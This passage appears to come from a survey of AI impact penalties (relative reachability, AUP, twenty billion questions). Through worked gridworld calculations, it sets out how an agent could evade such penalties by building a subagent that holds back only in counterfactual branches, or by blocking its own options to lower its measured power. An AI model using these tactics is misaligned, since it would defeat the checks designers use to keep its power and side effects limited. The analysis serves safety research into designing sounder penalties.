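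Lindner and colleagues also propose using a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The agent would have no incentive to undo anything downstream of the goal state but could undo its other effects. An unbroken vase is downstream of "the vase is off the belt", while a draft through the hall is not downstream of "the agent is at the store". The designer needs both the graph and a clear goal state. Lindner and colleagues leave tasks without a clear goal state as an open problem. Neither they nor Krakovna and colleagues tested their remedies on an example like the door.

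### When doing nothing does harm

All of these methods except the starting-state baseline compare the agent with an idle one, and this comparison fails when doing nothing is dangerous. The agent on the winding road is not penalized for spilling the coffee because an idle agent would let go of the wheel and crash.

Without rollouts, a penalty on every difference has the opposite fault, because it can penalize the agent for preventing a crash. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent is running. If steering lets it drive on indefinitely, steering is worth 250 with γ = 0.996, while letting go of the wheel is worth only the 1 point for the current step. The AUP penalty for steering is then 249. The usual scaling divides this by the value of doing nothing, which is 1, so with λ = 0.67 the agent loses about 167 points for steering.

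Starting the baseline earlier solves the problem only if the car was parked at the time. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take over from a human driver at full speed, and then a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start also ends in a crash.

They conclude that the baseline should be a safe policy, whereas Krakovna and colleagues want it only to filter out what the agent didn't cause. On both views, the no-op is a suitable baseline for a cleaning robot, which does no harm by standing still. In the car, it fails on both views, because it is unsafe and because the agent would be the cause of the crash. "Doing nothing" could instead mean that nobody ever switched the agent on, a definition Krakovna and colleagues attribute to Armstrong and Levinstein. The car might then still be in the garage, but this baseline is hard to express as a policy.

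The usual reference point is still doing nothing, according to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). The paper also describes an alternative by Kosoy, which uses the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to a human. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures harm against a reference action, which the designer can specify in advance or take from an existing policy.

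Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives each action its own safe default. The default for sending an email is to save a draft, and the default for paying an invoice is to prepare the payment for somebody's approval. The agent's toll is the difference in risk between the action and its default, assuming that the same fixed policy takes over afterwards. A contract sets the defaults in advance, so the operator can't choose a risky default later to make the toll look small.

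This seems better suited to office work than to driving, because steering through a bend can't be done as a draft first. Chen's method also needs a simulator, a causal model or estimates from logged data to predict the losses. It counts losses only up to a fixed final time and gives no credit for actions that reduce risk, so an agent that was penalized for opening the door might still have no reason to close it.

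Overman and Bayati assume that the default action causes no loss, but acknowledge that finding such an action can be difficult. In a second experiment, they used text adventure games with no option to do nothing. Their default was the available choice with the fewest ethical violations, and they counted only violations beyond that minimum. Under this rule, spilling the coffee would count, because the agent could have stayed on the road without spilling it. The rule still requires someone to decide what a violation is.

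### Deciding which changes matter

Lindner and colleagues argue that impact penalties in general need this kind of judgment. They describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction produces a little toxic waste and another produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen, the penalty favors the toxic one. With a large enough weight on the penalty, the system shuts the plant down, and reducing the weight still doesn't make the penalty distinguish poison from oxygen.

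Krakovna took a similar view in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). She thought it was probably impossible to build a useful impact measure that takes no account of human values. She cited Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may not mind if it is ordinary water, but the agent can't tell whether the spill matters without knowing something about what they want.

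The argument for doing without such knowledge is that measures based on options already capture part of it. Hitting a pedestrian removes far more options than scaring away a pigeon, so it gets a larger penalty even if nobody has ranked the two. The argument is weaker for a choice between running over one cat and several pigeons, because people have definite views about that choice and there is little reason to expect a count of lost options to match them.

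A designer can improve on equal weights without specifying every human value. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about and learning those weights from human feedback. They also mention work by Shah and colleagues, who infer preferences from the starting state by assuming that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

These weights matter more when delays are long. In a chaotic environment, small disturbances grow, so after a long rollout almost any action leads to a world that differs from the baseline in many ways, including the weather. Lindner and colleagues expect that in such an environment, a heavily weighted penalty would stop the agent from acting at all, while a lightly weighted one would let real harm through along with the noise. Extending the horizon to include slow harms therefore also makes the penalty count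 more changes that nobody cares about.

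## How building a subagent escapes the penalty

A vase on a conveyor belt moves the same way until somebody lifts it off, but a subagent, such as a second robot with its own program, reacts to events. The penalties described so far apply only to the agent that built the subagent.

Stuart Armstrong raised the problem in *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), a few years before relative reachability and AUP. An AI system limited to a fixed number of computer cycles can respect the limit and still build a second system without one. Getting a system to accept its off button helps little if its subagents keep running after it is shut down. In 2020 Armstrong worked out the consequences for impact penalties in a series of blog posts, which he then combined into *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*.

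### The two buttons

His example is a gridworld in which robots move one square per turn, horizontally or vertically. The agent can also handle objects in the eight squares around it, and the parts for a second robot are within its reach. The task reward is 1 point the first time any robot steps on a blue button. The penalty measures changes in the agent's attainable utility for a single auxiliary reward, which is 1 point the first time any robot steps on a red button.

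The agent starts eight moves from the red button, so its attainable utility is γ⁸, or 0.66 with γ = 0.95. From one move away, it would be 0.95. Pressing the button does no harm in itself, but being close to it stands for power, the ability to do something easily if the agent tried.

This is clearer in Armstrong's first version of the example, where a robot could reach the red button only by teleporting, and permanently gained that ability by stepping on one of several glowing squares. The penalty on being able to reach the red button kept the agent off the squares, as intended. But a subagent could walk straight to one and teleport to the blue button.

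### Why the building steps can be free

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, a no-op never incurs a penalty, whichever measure of deviation the designer chose and whatever else is happening in the world. Once the subagent is running, the agent can therefore perform no-ops forever without penalty, and only the earlier steps could incur one.

Suppose the agent spends a turn attaching an arm to the second robot. The agent is still eight moves from the red button, just as it would be if it had waited. If its goal were now to get the red button pressed, its best plan would be to walk there. The half-built robot would neither help nor block it, so the penalty for attaching the arm is zero.

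The last step, giving the robot its legs and switching it on, still doesn't change the agent's attainable utility, though it looks more dangerous. In Armstrong's example, the agent programs the robot to do nothing for its first two turns, so the agent could reach the red button at least as fast as the robot, even if the button were right next to the robot.

The two-turn rule depends on the layout of this grid. Usually a capable helper would change how much of an auxiliary reward the agent could collect, and the agent would be penalized for the change. In Armstrong's general version, the subagent's behavior therefore depends on what the agent does. If the agent starts to pursue an auxiliary reward, the subagent helps or hinders it just enough that the agent can collect as much as it could have without the subagent, for instance by taking itself apart. Otherwise, the subagent works on the task.

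Suppose the agent could collect 10 points of some auxiliary reward if it waited, and 50 with the subagent's full help. The subagent is programmed to hold back when the agent pursues that reward, so that the agent can collect exactly 10 either way and the penalty is |10 − 10| = 0. Attainable utility is calculated as if the agent were pursuing the auxiliary reward, so it only covers the case in which the subagent holds back. In practice the agent never pursues that reward, so the subagent never has to hold back. Using many auxiliary rewards doesn't help much, because attainable utility is calculated for each one separately and the subagent only has to offset whichever one the agent is pursuing.

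The agent also has to fix the robot's program early, in a form that is hard to change, and then build the robot around it. If it built a capable robot before choosing the program, there would be a moment when it could use the robot for anything, including pressing the red button. If the parts use up resources, the subagent has to make up for those too.

One reader objected that this looks circular, since the subagent's behavior depends on whether the agent is maximizing the auxiliary reward, and what maximizes that reward depends on the subagent. Armstrong replied that the agent wrote the subagent's program and can arrange a clear sign, such as a move toward the red button. That seems right for the grid. He thought the building steps were the part of his general argument most open to criticism. He had some examples where an agent can build a subagent without penalty, but no proof that it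 always can and no proof that it can't.

### What rollouts change

The stepwise baseline without rollouts misses all delayed effects, so it is perhaps unsurprising that it misses subagents. Victoria Krakovna made this point in the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* and argued that the version with rollouts was worth examining instead. Armstrong examined it in *(In)action rollouts*. Whether this version catches subagents depends on which policy the rollouts follow.

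The designer might keep the no-op as the baseline action but let the rollouts follow some other fixed policy, such as steering along the road. The agent can then instruct its subagent to preserve the agent's ability to collect the auxiliary rewards while the agent follows the rollout policy, and to act freely as soon as the agent departs from it. In both predicted branches the agent follows the rollout policy, so the subagent preserves that ability and building the subagent incurs no penalty. In reality, the agent takes a no-op where the rollout policy would have steered. From then on the subagent can act freely, and the agent's no-ops still incur no penalty.

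This complicates any attempt to fix the winding-road problem by giving the rollouts a more sensible default. If the designer changes the rollout policy, the baseline action has to change too. Armstrong also concludes that the same policy should be used for both.

Krakovna and colleagues use one policy, the no-op, for both the baseline action and the rollouts. The rollouts therefore match what happens after the subagent starts, when the agent is idle and the subagent is working. The subagent can't tell the prediction from reality, so it can't behave well in one and badly in the other.

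Armstrong at first thought a small signal would get around this. The agent would take an action almost identical to a no-op, so that the subagent could tell it was not in a rollout. A commenter called Gurkenglas pointed out that the signal is itself an action, and the penalty for it compares a future in which the agent signaled and the subagent acted freely with one in which the agent waited. Armstrong corrected his summary and accepted that the subagent is never completely free with no-op rollouts.

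Rollouts that follow the agent's actual policy are equivalent to no-op rollouts here, because the agent's policy is to do nothing once the subagent is running. When the agent switches the subagent on, the penalty therefore compares the whole future with the subagent to the whole future without it, with the agent idle in both, which is the same as using an inaction baseline that starts when the subagent is built.

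Krakovna thought this limited the problem considerably, because the agent only escapes the penalty if the subagent never achieves any of the auxiliary rewards, and the designer chooses those rewards. She suggested a reward for reaching any state other than the one just before the subagent existed. In the branch where the agent waits, that state continues and earns nothing, while in the other branch the subagent moves and earns the reward. This works in a grid where nothing moves by itself. But in a world with weather and other people, both branches leave the old state within a second, so this reward would no longer distinguish them.

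Armstrong replied that the penalty for building a subagent must also be larger than the penalty for doing the task in some acceptable way, and that a subagent with fine control over the auxiliary rewards may well be the option with the smallest penalty. Krakovna agreed that the comparison matters and gave an example that weakened her own case. On the winding road, a stepwise penalty with no-op rollouts penalizes the driver at every bend, because letting go of the wheel would mean a crash. If the penalty is 1 point per bend, a road with 20 bends adds up to 20 points. An agent that builds a driver and then sits still is penalized for the difference only once. She regarded this as a general fault of no-op rollouts that needed fixing anyway.

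### Twenty-eight turns or nine

With the plain inaction baseline, no-ops no longer have zero penalty. The penalty still compares the agent's situation with a world in which it never did anything. In this grid, that world stays at the starting position, where the attainable utility is γ⁸ at every step.

Suppose for now that the designer penalizes only increases. The penalty is then

max(V(s) − γ⁸, 0)

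where V(s) is the agent's attainable utility for the red button in state s. The agent pays on every turn that it is less than eight moves from the red button.

The short route to the blue button takes nine turns and passes directly above the red one. If each of the first seven moves brings the agent one square closer to the red button, the discounted penalties on the approach add up to about 0.84 with γ = 0.95 and a penalty weight of 1. Reaching the blue button after nine turns is worth only 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63, so the agent instead takes a winding corridor that stays at least eight moves from the red button. A one-way door just before the blue button cuts off the way back to the red one, so the agent incurs no penalty at the end either. This route takes 28 turns and is worth 0.95²⁸ ≈ 0.24.

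A subagent can take the short way without the agent incurring a penalty. If the agent needs ten turns to build it, the subagent reaches the blue button on turn 19, for a value of 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.38. Building the subagent is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 turns. A ten-turn build would still be worthwhile if it incurred up to 0.14 in discounted penalties.

The penalty stays at zero because V(s) describes what the agent itself could do. When the subagent is standing right above the red button, it could press the button on the next move, but the agent is back at its starting square, eight moves away. Armstrong calls this kind of penalty indexical because its definition refers to one particular agent. Relative reachability and AUP are both indexical. A non-indexical penalty measures the state of the world regardless of who could change it.

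This works only if the agent gives up control of the subagent, so the agent gains the most from a subagent that won't obey it. If the subagent obeyed when the agent shouted "go south", the agent's best plan for getting the red button pressed would be to shout. The agent's attainable utility would rise to 0.95 as soon as the subagent got there, and the agent would incur the full penalty.

The penalty also limits where the subagent can go. Suppose the red button lies in the short corridor, so that any robot going that way has to step on it. As the subagent approaches the button, the agent could collect the auxiliary reward just by waiting, so V(s) rises toward 1 and the agent incurs a penalty. The subagent therefore has to go the long way round. Building it can still be worthwhile, because without the one-way door, the end of the long corridor is less than eight moves from the red button, and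 the agent would incur a penalty by walking there itself.

If the auxiliary reward is changed so that a robot gets it only by staying on the red button for an odd number of turns, the subagent can still walk straight across without causing a penalty, by pausing one extra turn to make the number even. The agent would be penalized for doing the same, because its attainable utility is calculated on the assumption that it would stay for an odd number of turns if it got the chance.

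The designer wanted the agent not to gain the power to press the button, but gets only a subagent that doesn't press it. In the teleporter version, the subagent is free to learn to teleport as long as it stays off the red button. That is much weaker protection if the worry is about power. Armstrong expects that a subagent could become very powerful without changing the auxiliary rewards much, and could then control them completely.

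### Adding the subagent's power to the penalty

The obvious fix is to also count what the subagent could do. When the subagent is above the red button, it could move south, and the agent could have programmed it to do so.

Armstrong replies that the subagent need not be able to make choices. It could be a machine that drives in a straight line, or a boulder that the agent sets rolling past the red button. The boulder can't decide to go south, because its momentum and the laws of physics fix where it goes. A subagent with a hardwired program can't go south either, for the same reason. A penalty on what the subagent could do therefore needs a rule for which parts of the world could have acted differently, and there is no clear way to separate a robot from a boulder.

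Armstrong had already tried to define a subagent in the 2015 post and given up. He asks whether a corporation is one, or an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally exchange messages. A pile of rocks with water running through it might be a sculpture or a slow computer. His best candidate was an intelligence that plans and reacts to events, but an agent would program its subagents not to react in whatever way the definition specified. As he wrote in *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), if the definition is imperfect, the agent has reason to build something just outside it. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that the agent may not need to build anything, since it could persuade a person to do the work.

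One commenter on Armstrong's summary proposed dropping the comparison with doing nothing and penalizing the attainable utility itself. He saw that this could give the agent a reason to stop humans from getting too good at the auxiliary goal, because the formula doesn't distinguish people from subagents. Alexander Turner, who led the work on AUP, partly disagreed. He thought an agent that could see the whole world would only have a reason to stop people from actually pursuing that goal, and he called the idea "pretty decent" for an agent with a limited view of the world. Neither man developed the proposal further.

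### Power gained and power lost

Everything in the example so far concerned a penalty on increases. Penalties on losses hold up much better.

Armstrong changes the world so that the agent starts 15 moves from the red button and receives a penalty when its attainable utility drops below γ¹⁵, about 0.46. The parts on the floor no longer include legs, so the agent has to give its own legs to the subagent if the subagent is to walk.

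Without legs, the agent can't reach the red button itself. If it builds an independent subagent that never goes there, the agent's attainable utility is zero and it incurs a penalty of 0.46 on every turn. If the subagent does go there, the reward is given once and nobody can collect it again, so the agent is still penalized. The agent can avoid this by building a subagent that obeys it. As long as the agent could order the subagent onto the red button in time, its attainable utility stays high, and it can then send the subagent past the red button to the blue one.

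Let b be the attainable utility in the baseline world, a the utility the agent can now secure given how the subagent is programmed, and p the utility the two could secure if both tried. The two could always do at least as well together, so p ≥ a. The pair's loss, max(b − p, 0), is therefore never more than the agent's loss, max(b − a, 0), and a penalty that limits the agent's loss also limits the pair's. But limiting the agent's gain does not limit the pair's gain, which can be larger. For example, if b = 10, a = 10 and p = 100, the agent's gain is 0 and the pair's gain is 90.

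Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, reaches a similar view of penalties that preserve an agent's flexibility. When resources are limited and the future is uncertain, he expects these penalties to favor subagents that the agent can easily stop or give a new target.

AUP counts both gains and losses in what the agent can do. The agent therefore wants a subagent that it controls, so that it loses nothing, but that never makes it stronger than the baseline by obeying. Armstrong thinks this is possible and compares it to carrying a bank card but little cash. In the grid, suppose the agent could have reached the red button in eight moves and has given the subagent the only pair of legs. The subagent must then stay within eight moves of the red button and, if ordered there, arrive after exactly eight. Because the order never comes, the subagent can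 spend its time on the blue button.

In the extreme case, the agent is confined inside a subagent that has promised to obey it in circumstances that will never arise. The subagent has the same goal, and the penalty restricts it only mildly because it refers to the confined agent.

A subagent undermines the penalty on gains, which is a problem for designers because AUP needed that penalty to pass the off-switch test that Turner and colleagues ran. The agent left the switch alone only when the penalty counted gains as well as losses.

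### Twenty billion questions

A non-indexical penalty avoids the difficulty by leaving abilities out. The best-known proposal, "twenty billion questions", comes from Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017). The designer describes the world by a huge number of varied facts. The paper's examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI system that took over the world would affect many of these facts, while one that quietly did a small job would affect almost none.

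For the baseline they use a world in which the system never came on. Its start signal passes through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing. Write X for the event that the signal gets through and ¬X for the event that it doesn't, and let V_w be the list of values that all the variables take in a possible world w. The penalty is

R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

or the largest difference that switching the system on makes to the probability of any one list of values. The system then maximizes u − μR, where u is its task and μ the weight on the penalty. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the system works with its own best estimate of R.

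Taken literally, the maximum is a poor choice. With billions of variables, there are so many possible lists that each has a tiny probability. Suppose a million lists are equally likely without the system, and a completely different million are equally likely with it. No list's probability has changed by more than one in a million. The formula would give a large value for a system that forced the world into one predictable state, but a very small value for a change spread over many states. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions could also work. In the 2020 posts, Armstrong describes the measure as a difference in the expected values of the variables, which doesn't have this fault.

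Under this measure, the agent receives the same penalty for a change in Dhaka's air pressure whether it makes the change itself or a subagent does. The agent can still build a subagent, because the penalty depends on changes in the world rather than on power, but acting through one doesn't reduce the penalty.

That holds only for the inaction baseline. With the stepwise baseline and no rollouts, the two states are identical when the agent takes no-ops, so the twenty billion questions have the same answers in both. Armstrong's results for the three measures follow.

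| Penalty | Can the agent build a subagent? | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | yes | penalty neutralized | penalty holds |
| Relative reachability | yes | penalty neutralized | penalty holds |
| AUP | probably | penalty neutralized | penalty mostly neutralized |

If the stepwise baseline comes with no-op rollouts, the last column applies instead.

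The second and third rows differ more because the penalties count different changes than because one measures reachability and the other utility. Relative reachability usually penalizes only losses, while Turner and colleagues chose to make AUP penalize gains as well. Armstrong acknowledges that swapping these choices would swap the results. He still thinks the problem is worse for AUP, because AUP was meant to keep the agent weak.

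Naiff and Goel agree that building a subagent doesn't directly defeat relative reachability, but they point out that the measure lets the agent gain power, which defeats it another way. A powerful enough agent can take drastic actions and still be able to reach every state. If it owned a factory that could replace any vase exactly, for example, breaking a vase would put no state out of reach. Naiff and Goel expect the twenty billion questions measure to suffer less from this problem, though Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an extremely powerful system could take control of the variables and set them to whatever values it liked. The measure therefore has to stop the system before it becomes that powerful.

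However, such a system may do nothing useful. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest starting with a very large μ and lowering it until the system acts, but they don't trust this method. A designer could lower μ a million times without any effect, and the next step might skip the safe range and reach a dangerous one. There may be no safe range at all, because news that the system had done anything could spread and change the future in ways the system can predict.

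Newer penalties don't fit neatly into the table. Overman and Bayati's penalty, built from overseers' scores, doesn't depend on what one agent could do, and an overseer could in principle give a low score to a patch that launches a second program. But the cautious baseline action still has a penalty of zero, so if the overseers miss the launch, the formula doesn't penalize the agent for what the program does while the agent waits.

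### An argument without an experiment

Armstrong has a general derivation as well as the grid, but the derivation assumes that a suitable program for the subagent exists. With many auxiliary rewards, that program has to satisfy many constraints at once on the agent's strength, the subagent's strength, and how the subagent responds to orders. He argues that a capable subagent can meet constraints that a simple machine couldn't, and says he found solutions in simple cases. The penalty can also be above zero, as long as it is lower than for the other ways of getting the job done.

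Some readers of the posts doubted this step. One noted that an agent able to build subagents could also build one devoted to a single auxiliary reward. If that were easier than building a general subagent, using the parts for a general one would lower the agent's attainable utility for every auxiliary reward, and the agent would be penalized for the loss. Armstrong's answer, in effect, was that a strong enough subagent can raise the agent's prospects again by helping it. This doesn't cover the steps before the subagent is strong enough, which he had called the part most open to criticism.

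Another reader concluded that a robust penalty would have to take responsibility into account, as people do when they ask who should pay for a vase that a couple's young son broke. Turner called responsibility a red herring and pointed out that simple measures had already scaled to complex environments. He had SafeLife in mind, which tested whether agents wrecked green patterns. It didn't test whether they handed their work to another agent, so it provides little evidence about subagents. Turner agreed with Armstrong on the main point, that a capable agent could hold its measured power constant while its real power grew, and he went on to try a penalty based on the agent's own goal instead of auxiliary ones. Armstrong came to see the subagent as only the clearest case of an agent that restricts its own future actions.

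No one seems to have published an experiment in which a trained agent escapes an impact penalty by building a subagent. In 2020 Turner suggested Armstrong's gridworld as a good project for a newcomer to the field, and Krakovna believed that Armstrong was already working on an implementation, but no results appear to have followed. Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, none of which let the agent build anything. Naiff and Goel restate the argument and call for tests in simplified worlds, but don't run any.

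An experiment on Armstrong's own grid would be of limited use. A planner with a perfect model, and with actions for assembling and programming the second robot, would choose to build it because 0.38 is more than 0.24. A more informative experiment would test whether a learning agent finds ten building steps that earn nothing until the subagent reaches the button, and whether those steps still incur no penalty when the parts cost something and there are thirty auxiliary rewards instead of one.

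## Commitments that lower the penalty

Even without a second robot, an agent can get around a penalty on what it could do by restricting its own later actions. In another of Armstrong's examples from 2020, a robot gains by ruling out a move it was never going to make.

People restrict themselves too, though usually for a different reason. Strotz (1956) concluded in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that people who choose the best plan today generally won't want to follow it later, even if nothing unexpected happens. Suppose a woman gives today's rewards a weight of 1, tomorrow's 0.6 and the next day's 0.5. On Monday she compares 10 points on Tuesday with 15 on Wednesday. They are worth 6 and 7.5 to her, so she plans to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 10 and 9, so she takes the 10. Her preferences are time-inconsistent, meaning they change just because time passes.

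If she sees this coming, she can precommit by giving up the Tuesday option on Monday. Strotz's first example is Odysseus, who tells his crew to tie him up and ignore him if he begs for release. He also mentions Christmas savings clubs, which people join despite the poor returns, and his own choice to spread his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although being paid sooner would have let him earn interest. He thought people would precommit more often if the future were less uncertain, because uncertainty makes them willing to pay to keep their options open.

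The conflict disappears if each day of delay cuts the weight by the same factor. With γ = 0.8, the two rewards are worth 8 and 9.6 on Monday and 10 and 12 on Tuesday, so the woman waits. Strotz proved that this is the only form of discounting that always keeps plans consistent when weights depend only on the delay. It is also the standard form in reinforcement learning.

Artificial agents can still be inconsistent if their designers choose another rule. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of an agent that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead, so its horizon moves forward with each step. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) warns that a highly capable AI system with such preferences might constrain its future self, and recommends that programmers choose time-consistent preferences if they can. That advice wouldn't help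 with Armstrong's robot, which already discounts its reward at a constant rate.

### The robot that blocks itself

The robot can move one square in any of the four directions or do nothing. It earns r points the first time it stands on a blue button, which is eight squares east of its start. A red button lies three squares south of the midpoint of this route, seven moves from the start. The only auxiliary reward is p points for standing on the red button for the first time.

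The robot's attainable utility for the red button is pγⁿ when the button is n moves away. A move that changes this distance from n to m therefore has a penalty of p|γⁿ − γᵐ| under the stepwise baseline. On the short route to the blue button, the distance to the red button falls from seven to three and then rises back to seven, so the penalties add up to 2p(γ³ − γ⁷). A detour of 46 moves takes the robot up to 30 moves from the red button, and its total penalty is 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰).

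Now suppose the robot can block its own southward moves for the next n turns, where n is more than 30, without using up a turn. Its quickest way to the red button is then to stand above it, wait for the block to end and go south three times. Its attainable utility drops to pγⁿ⁺³, for a penalty of p(γ⁷ − γⁿ⁺³). The stepwise baseline penalizes this drop only once. Walking to the blue button adds no further penalty, because the earliest time the robot could reach the red button is the same from anywhere on the route.

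With γ = 0.8, r = 2, p = 1 and a block of 31 turns, the plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.336 | 0.605 | −0.27 |
| Long route | 0.000 | 0.417 | −0.42 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Block southward moves, then take the short route | 0.336 | 0.209 | +0.13 |

Without the block, the robot does best to stay where it is. With it, the robot blocks itself and walks to the blue button.

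Armstrong calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give something up to restrict its own later choices. This robot would trade up to 0.13 points for the block, so anyone who controlled the block could demand points for it. Strotz's savers rule out something they would otherwise do, but the robot was never going to go south, because the red button earns it no task reward. It gives up the option only because the penalty depends on what it could do.

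Armstrong's sums discount the reward but not the penalties. An agent that calculated this way would also be time-inconsistent in Strotz's sense, because the reward would gain weight relative to the penalties as it came closer. The example doesn't depend on this mismatch, however. If the penalty for each move is discounted like the reward, the short route scores about 0.09, and blocking first still scores 0.13.

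### How long the block has to be

Armstrong says that blocking beats both routes, but he leaves out a condition. It beats the short route only if

3γ⁴ − γⁿ < 2

For a very long block, this means γ must be below about 0.90. With γ = 0.95 and a block of 31 turns, the penalty is 0.52 for blocking and 0.32 for the short route, so the short route wins by 1.01 to 0.80. At that discount factor, a distant red button is still worth a lot, so shutting it off for 31 turns is a big change.

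However, the robot can block for 12 turns instead of 31. It then reaches the blue button with four turns of the block left, just enough time to walk back to the square above the red button. Its attainable utility therefore doesn't depend on where it is during the walk, and the total penalty is γ⁷ − γ¹⁵. This is smaller than the short route's penalty for every γ below 1. At γ = 0.95, blocking for 12 turns scores 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the short route. A robot that can choose the block's length can therefore always improve on the short route, and the condition applies to a robot that has only a long block available.

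Rollouts help only if they last longer than the block. After nine idle steps, a block of 31 turns is still in force in both branches, so the comparison still misses the robot's approach to the red button. After 40 idle steps, the block would have ended and the robot could go south again, so the comparison would take its position into account. But the robot could choose a permanent block instead, which at γ = 0.8 raises the penalty from 0.209 to 0.210.

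A temporary block can also let a real gain in power go unpenalized. Suppose the penalty counts only gains and uses the stepwise baseline without rollouts. Blocking is a loss of power, so it incurs no penalty. The robot then walks to the square above the red button and does nothing until the block ends. It is now three moves from the red button instead of seven, and no step has incurred a penalty. Walking there without the block would have incurred a penalty of 0.30.

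### The other baselines

The robot has an incentive to use the same tactic under the inaction and starting-state baselines. Only the robot moves in this world, so both baselines compare it with a robot that has stayed seven moves from the red button. The penalty at each step is p|γ⁷ − γⁿ|, where n is the current distance. With γ = 0.8, the penalties on the short route add up to 1.04.

A long block is a poor choice here, because the robot would be penalized on every turn for having too little ability to reach the red button. It needs to keep the button exactly seven turns away, which it could do with a time lock on southward moves that takes four turns to open. From any square on the short route, the robot could start the timer, be above the red button by the time the lock opened, and then go south three times. Its attainable utility would stay at γ⁷ throughout, so its penalty would be zero,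 and it would keep the full reward of 0.34. The time lock also has no penalty under the stepwise baseline.

Armstrong says that under these baselines the robot would gain by making sure it couldn't reach the red button in fewer than seven turns, but he doesn't describe a particular device for doing this. Alexander Turner agreed that the problem goes beyond the stepwise baseline. He expects an agent to accept a small loss to restrict its later abilities whenever reaching its main goal would also make it better at an auxiliary one.

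### Paying to remove an option nobody would choose

Economists have a closer parallel to this robot than the savings club. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe somebody who wants a vegetarian lunch but will crave a hamburger if it is on the menu. They give a menu A the value

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where both maxima range over the dishes on the menu, u measures how good a dish is without temptation and v how tempting it is. Say the vegetarian dish has u = 5 and v = 0, and the hamburger u = 1 and v = 3. With both on the menu, the diner orders the vegetarian dish, because 5 is more than 4, and the menu is worth 5 − 3 = 2. A menu without the hamburger is worth 5. The diner eats the same lunch either way and would still pay to have the hamburger taken off.

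The second maximum plays the same role as attainable utility in the robot's penalty, because both depend on the best available option, whether or not anyone takes it. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model the diner's preferences never change, so they don't consider the diner inconsistent. By their definition the robot isn't inconsistent either, though it may be under other definitions.

At least some people behave like this diner. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, paid people for a tedious task and tempted them to give up some of the money to read a sensational story. Between 23% and 36% preferred to have the story out of reach even though their rankings implied that they would resist it, and only one of those who faced the choice read it. Another 2.5% fit the usual model of inconsistency, in which people remove a temptation because they expect to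 give in. The experiment tested one mild temptation in a laboratory, so it can't establish how common either motive is elsewhere, but it shows that the two can be told apart.

The diner is better off without the hamburger because resisting it takes effort, but the robot's designer gets no similar benefit. The robot still takes the same walk to the same button, and the walk has become acceptable only because the penalty is lower.

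### Making the restriction part of the state

Rohin Shah, who summarized Armstrong's example in his *Alignment Newsletter*, pointed out that AUP normally produces a reward that depends only on the state and the action, and that agents with such rewards are typically time-consistent. The inconsistency arises because Armstrong puts the block outside the model of the world. If the state includes a variable for whether the robot's actions are restricted, blocking is an ordinary action that leads to a different state.

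Armstrong's follow-up post, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, makes the same point. He considers whether the inconsistency comes from resetting the stepwise baseline at every step or from the search over the agent's possible actions that defines attainable utility. Resetting alone doesn't cause the inconsistency, because a penalty that depends only on the last two states is an ordinary reward. The search gives the robot a reason to modify itself, since removing "south" from its list of actions changes the result. But the designer can keep the list fixed and add states in which going south has the same effect as doing nothing. The robot is then technically consistent, because it plans at the start to enter one of those states and walk to the blue button, and it never has a reason to change the plan.

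Shah's reply is correct, but it changes only the description. The robot still blocks itself first and scores 0.13. As Shah says, the reward still depends on whether the agent has restricted itself, which designers intuitively don't want.

A reader of the follow-up asked whether free actions of this kind exist, since an agent that can break its own legs should have that action in its model from the start. But even if the block takes up a turn, blocking first still scores about 0.06, which is better than staying put. And once the action is in the model, Shah's version of the problem applies.

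The same reader suggested that something outside the agent could calculate the penalty as if the agent had never restricted itself. That would work in this grid, because the short route would score −0.27 again and the robot would stay put. The reader also noted that if the outside calculation did account for restrictions, the agent could announce that it would always follow whichever policy achieves its goals with the lowest penalty. A calculation that treated this announcement as binding would exclude every other option, so attainable utility would reflect only what the agent was going to do.

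Ignoring self-imposed restrictions is harder outside a grid. A robot that locks a door and drops the key down a drain has restricted itself but also changed the building. Leaving the locked door out of the penalty calculation misses a real side effect, but including it lets the robot use doors to adjust its penalty. The designer would need a rule for telling self-restrictions from side effects, much like the missing rule for telling a subagent from a boulder. Overman and Bayati's penalty is built from overseers' scores, so a self-imposed restriction would lower it only if it affected those scores.

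### When a restriction is welcome

Turner thought self-restriction was sometimes good. An agent that needs more power for its task might gain only a narrow, specialized form of it to avoid the penalty for gaining power in general. A cleaning robot that has to get into one locked room could take the building's master key or have a key made that opens only that room. A penalty that leads the robot to choose the single-room key is working as intended.

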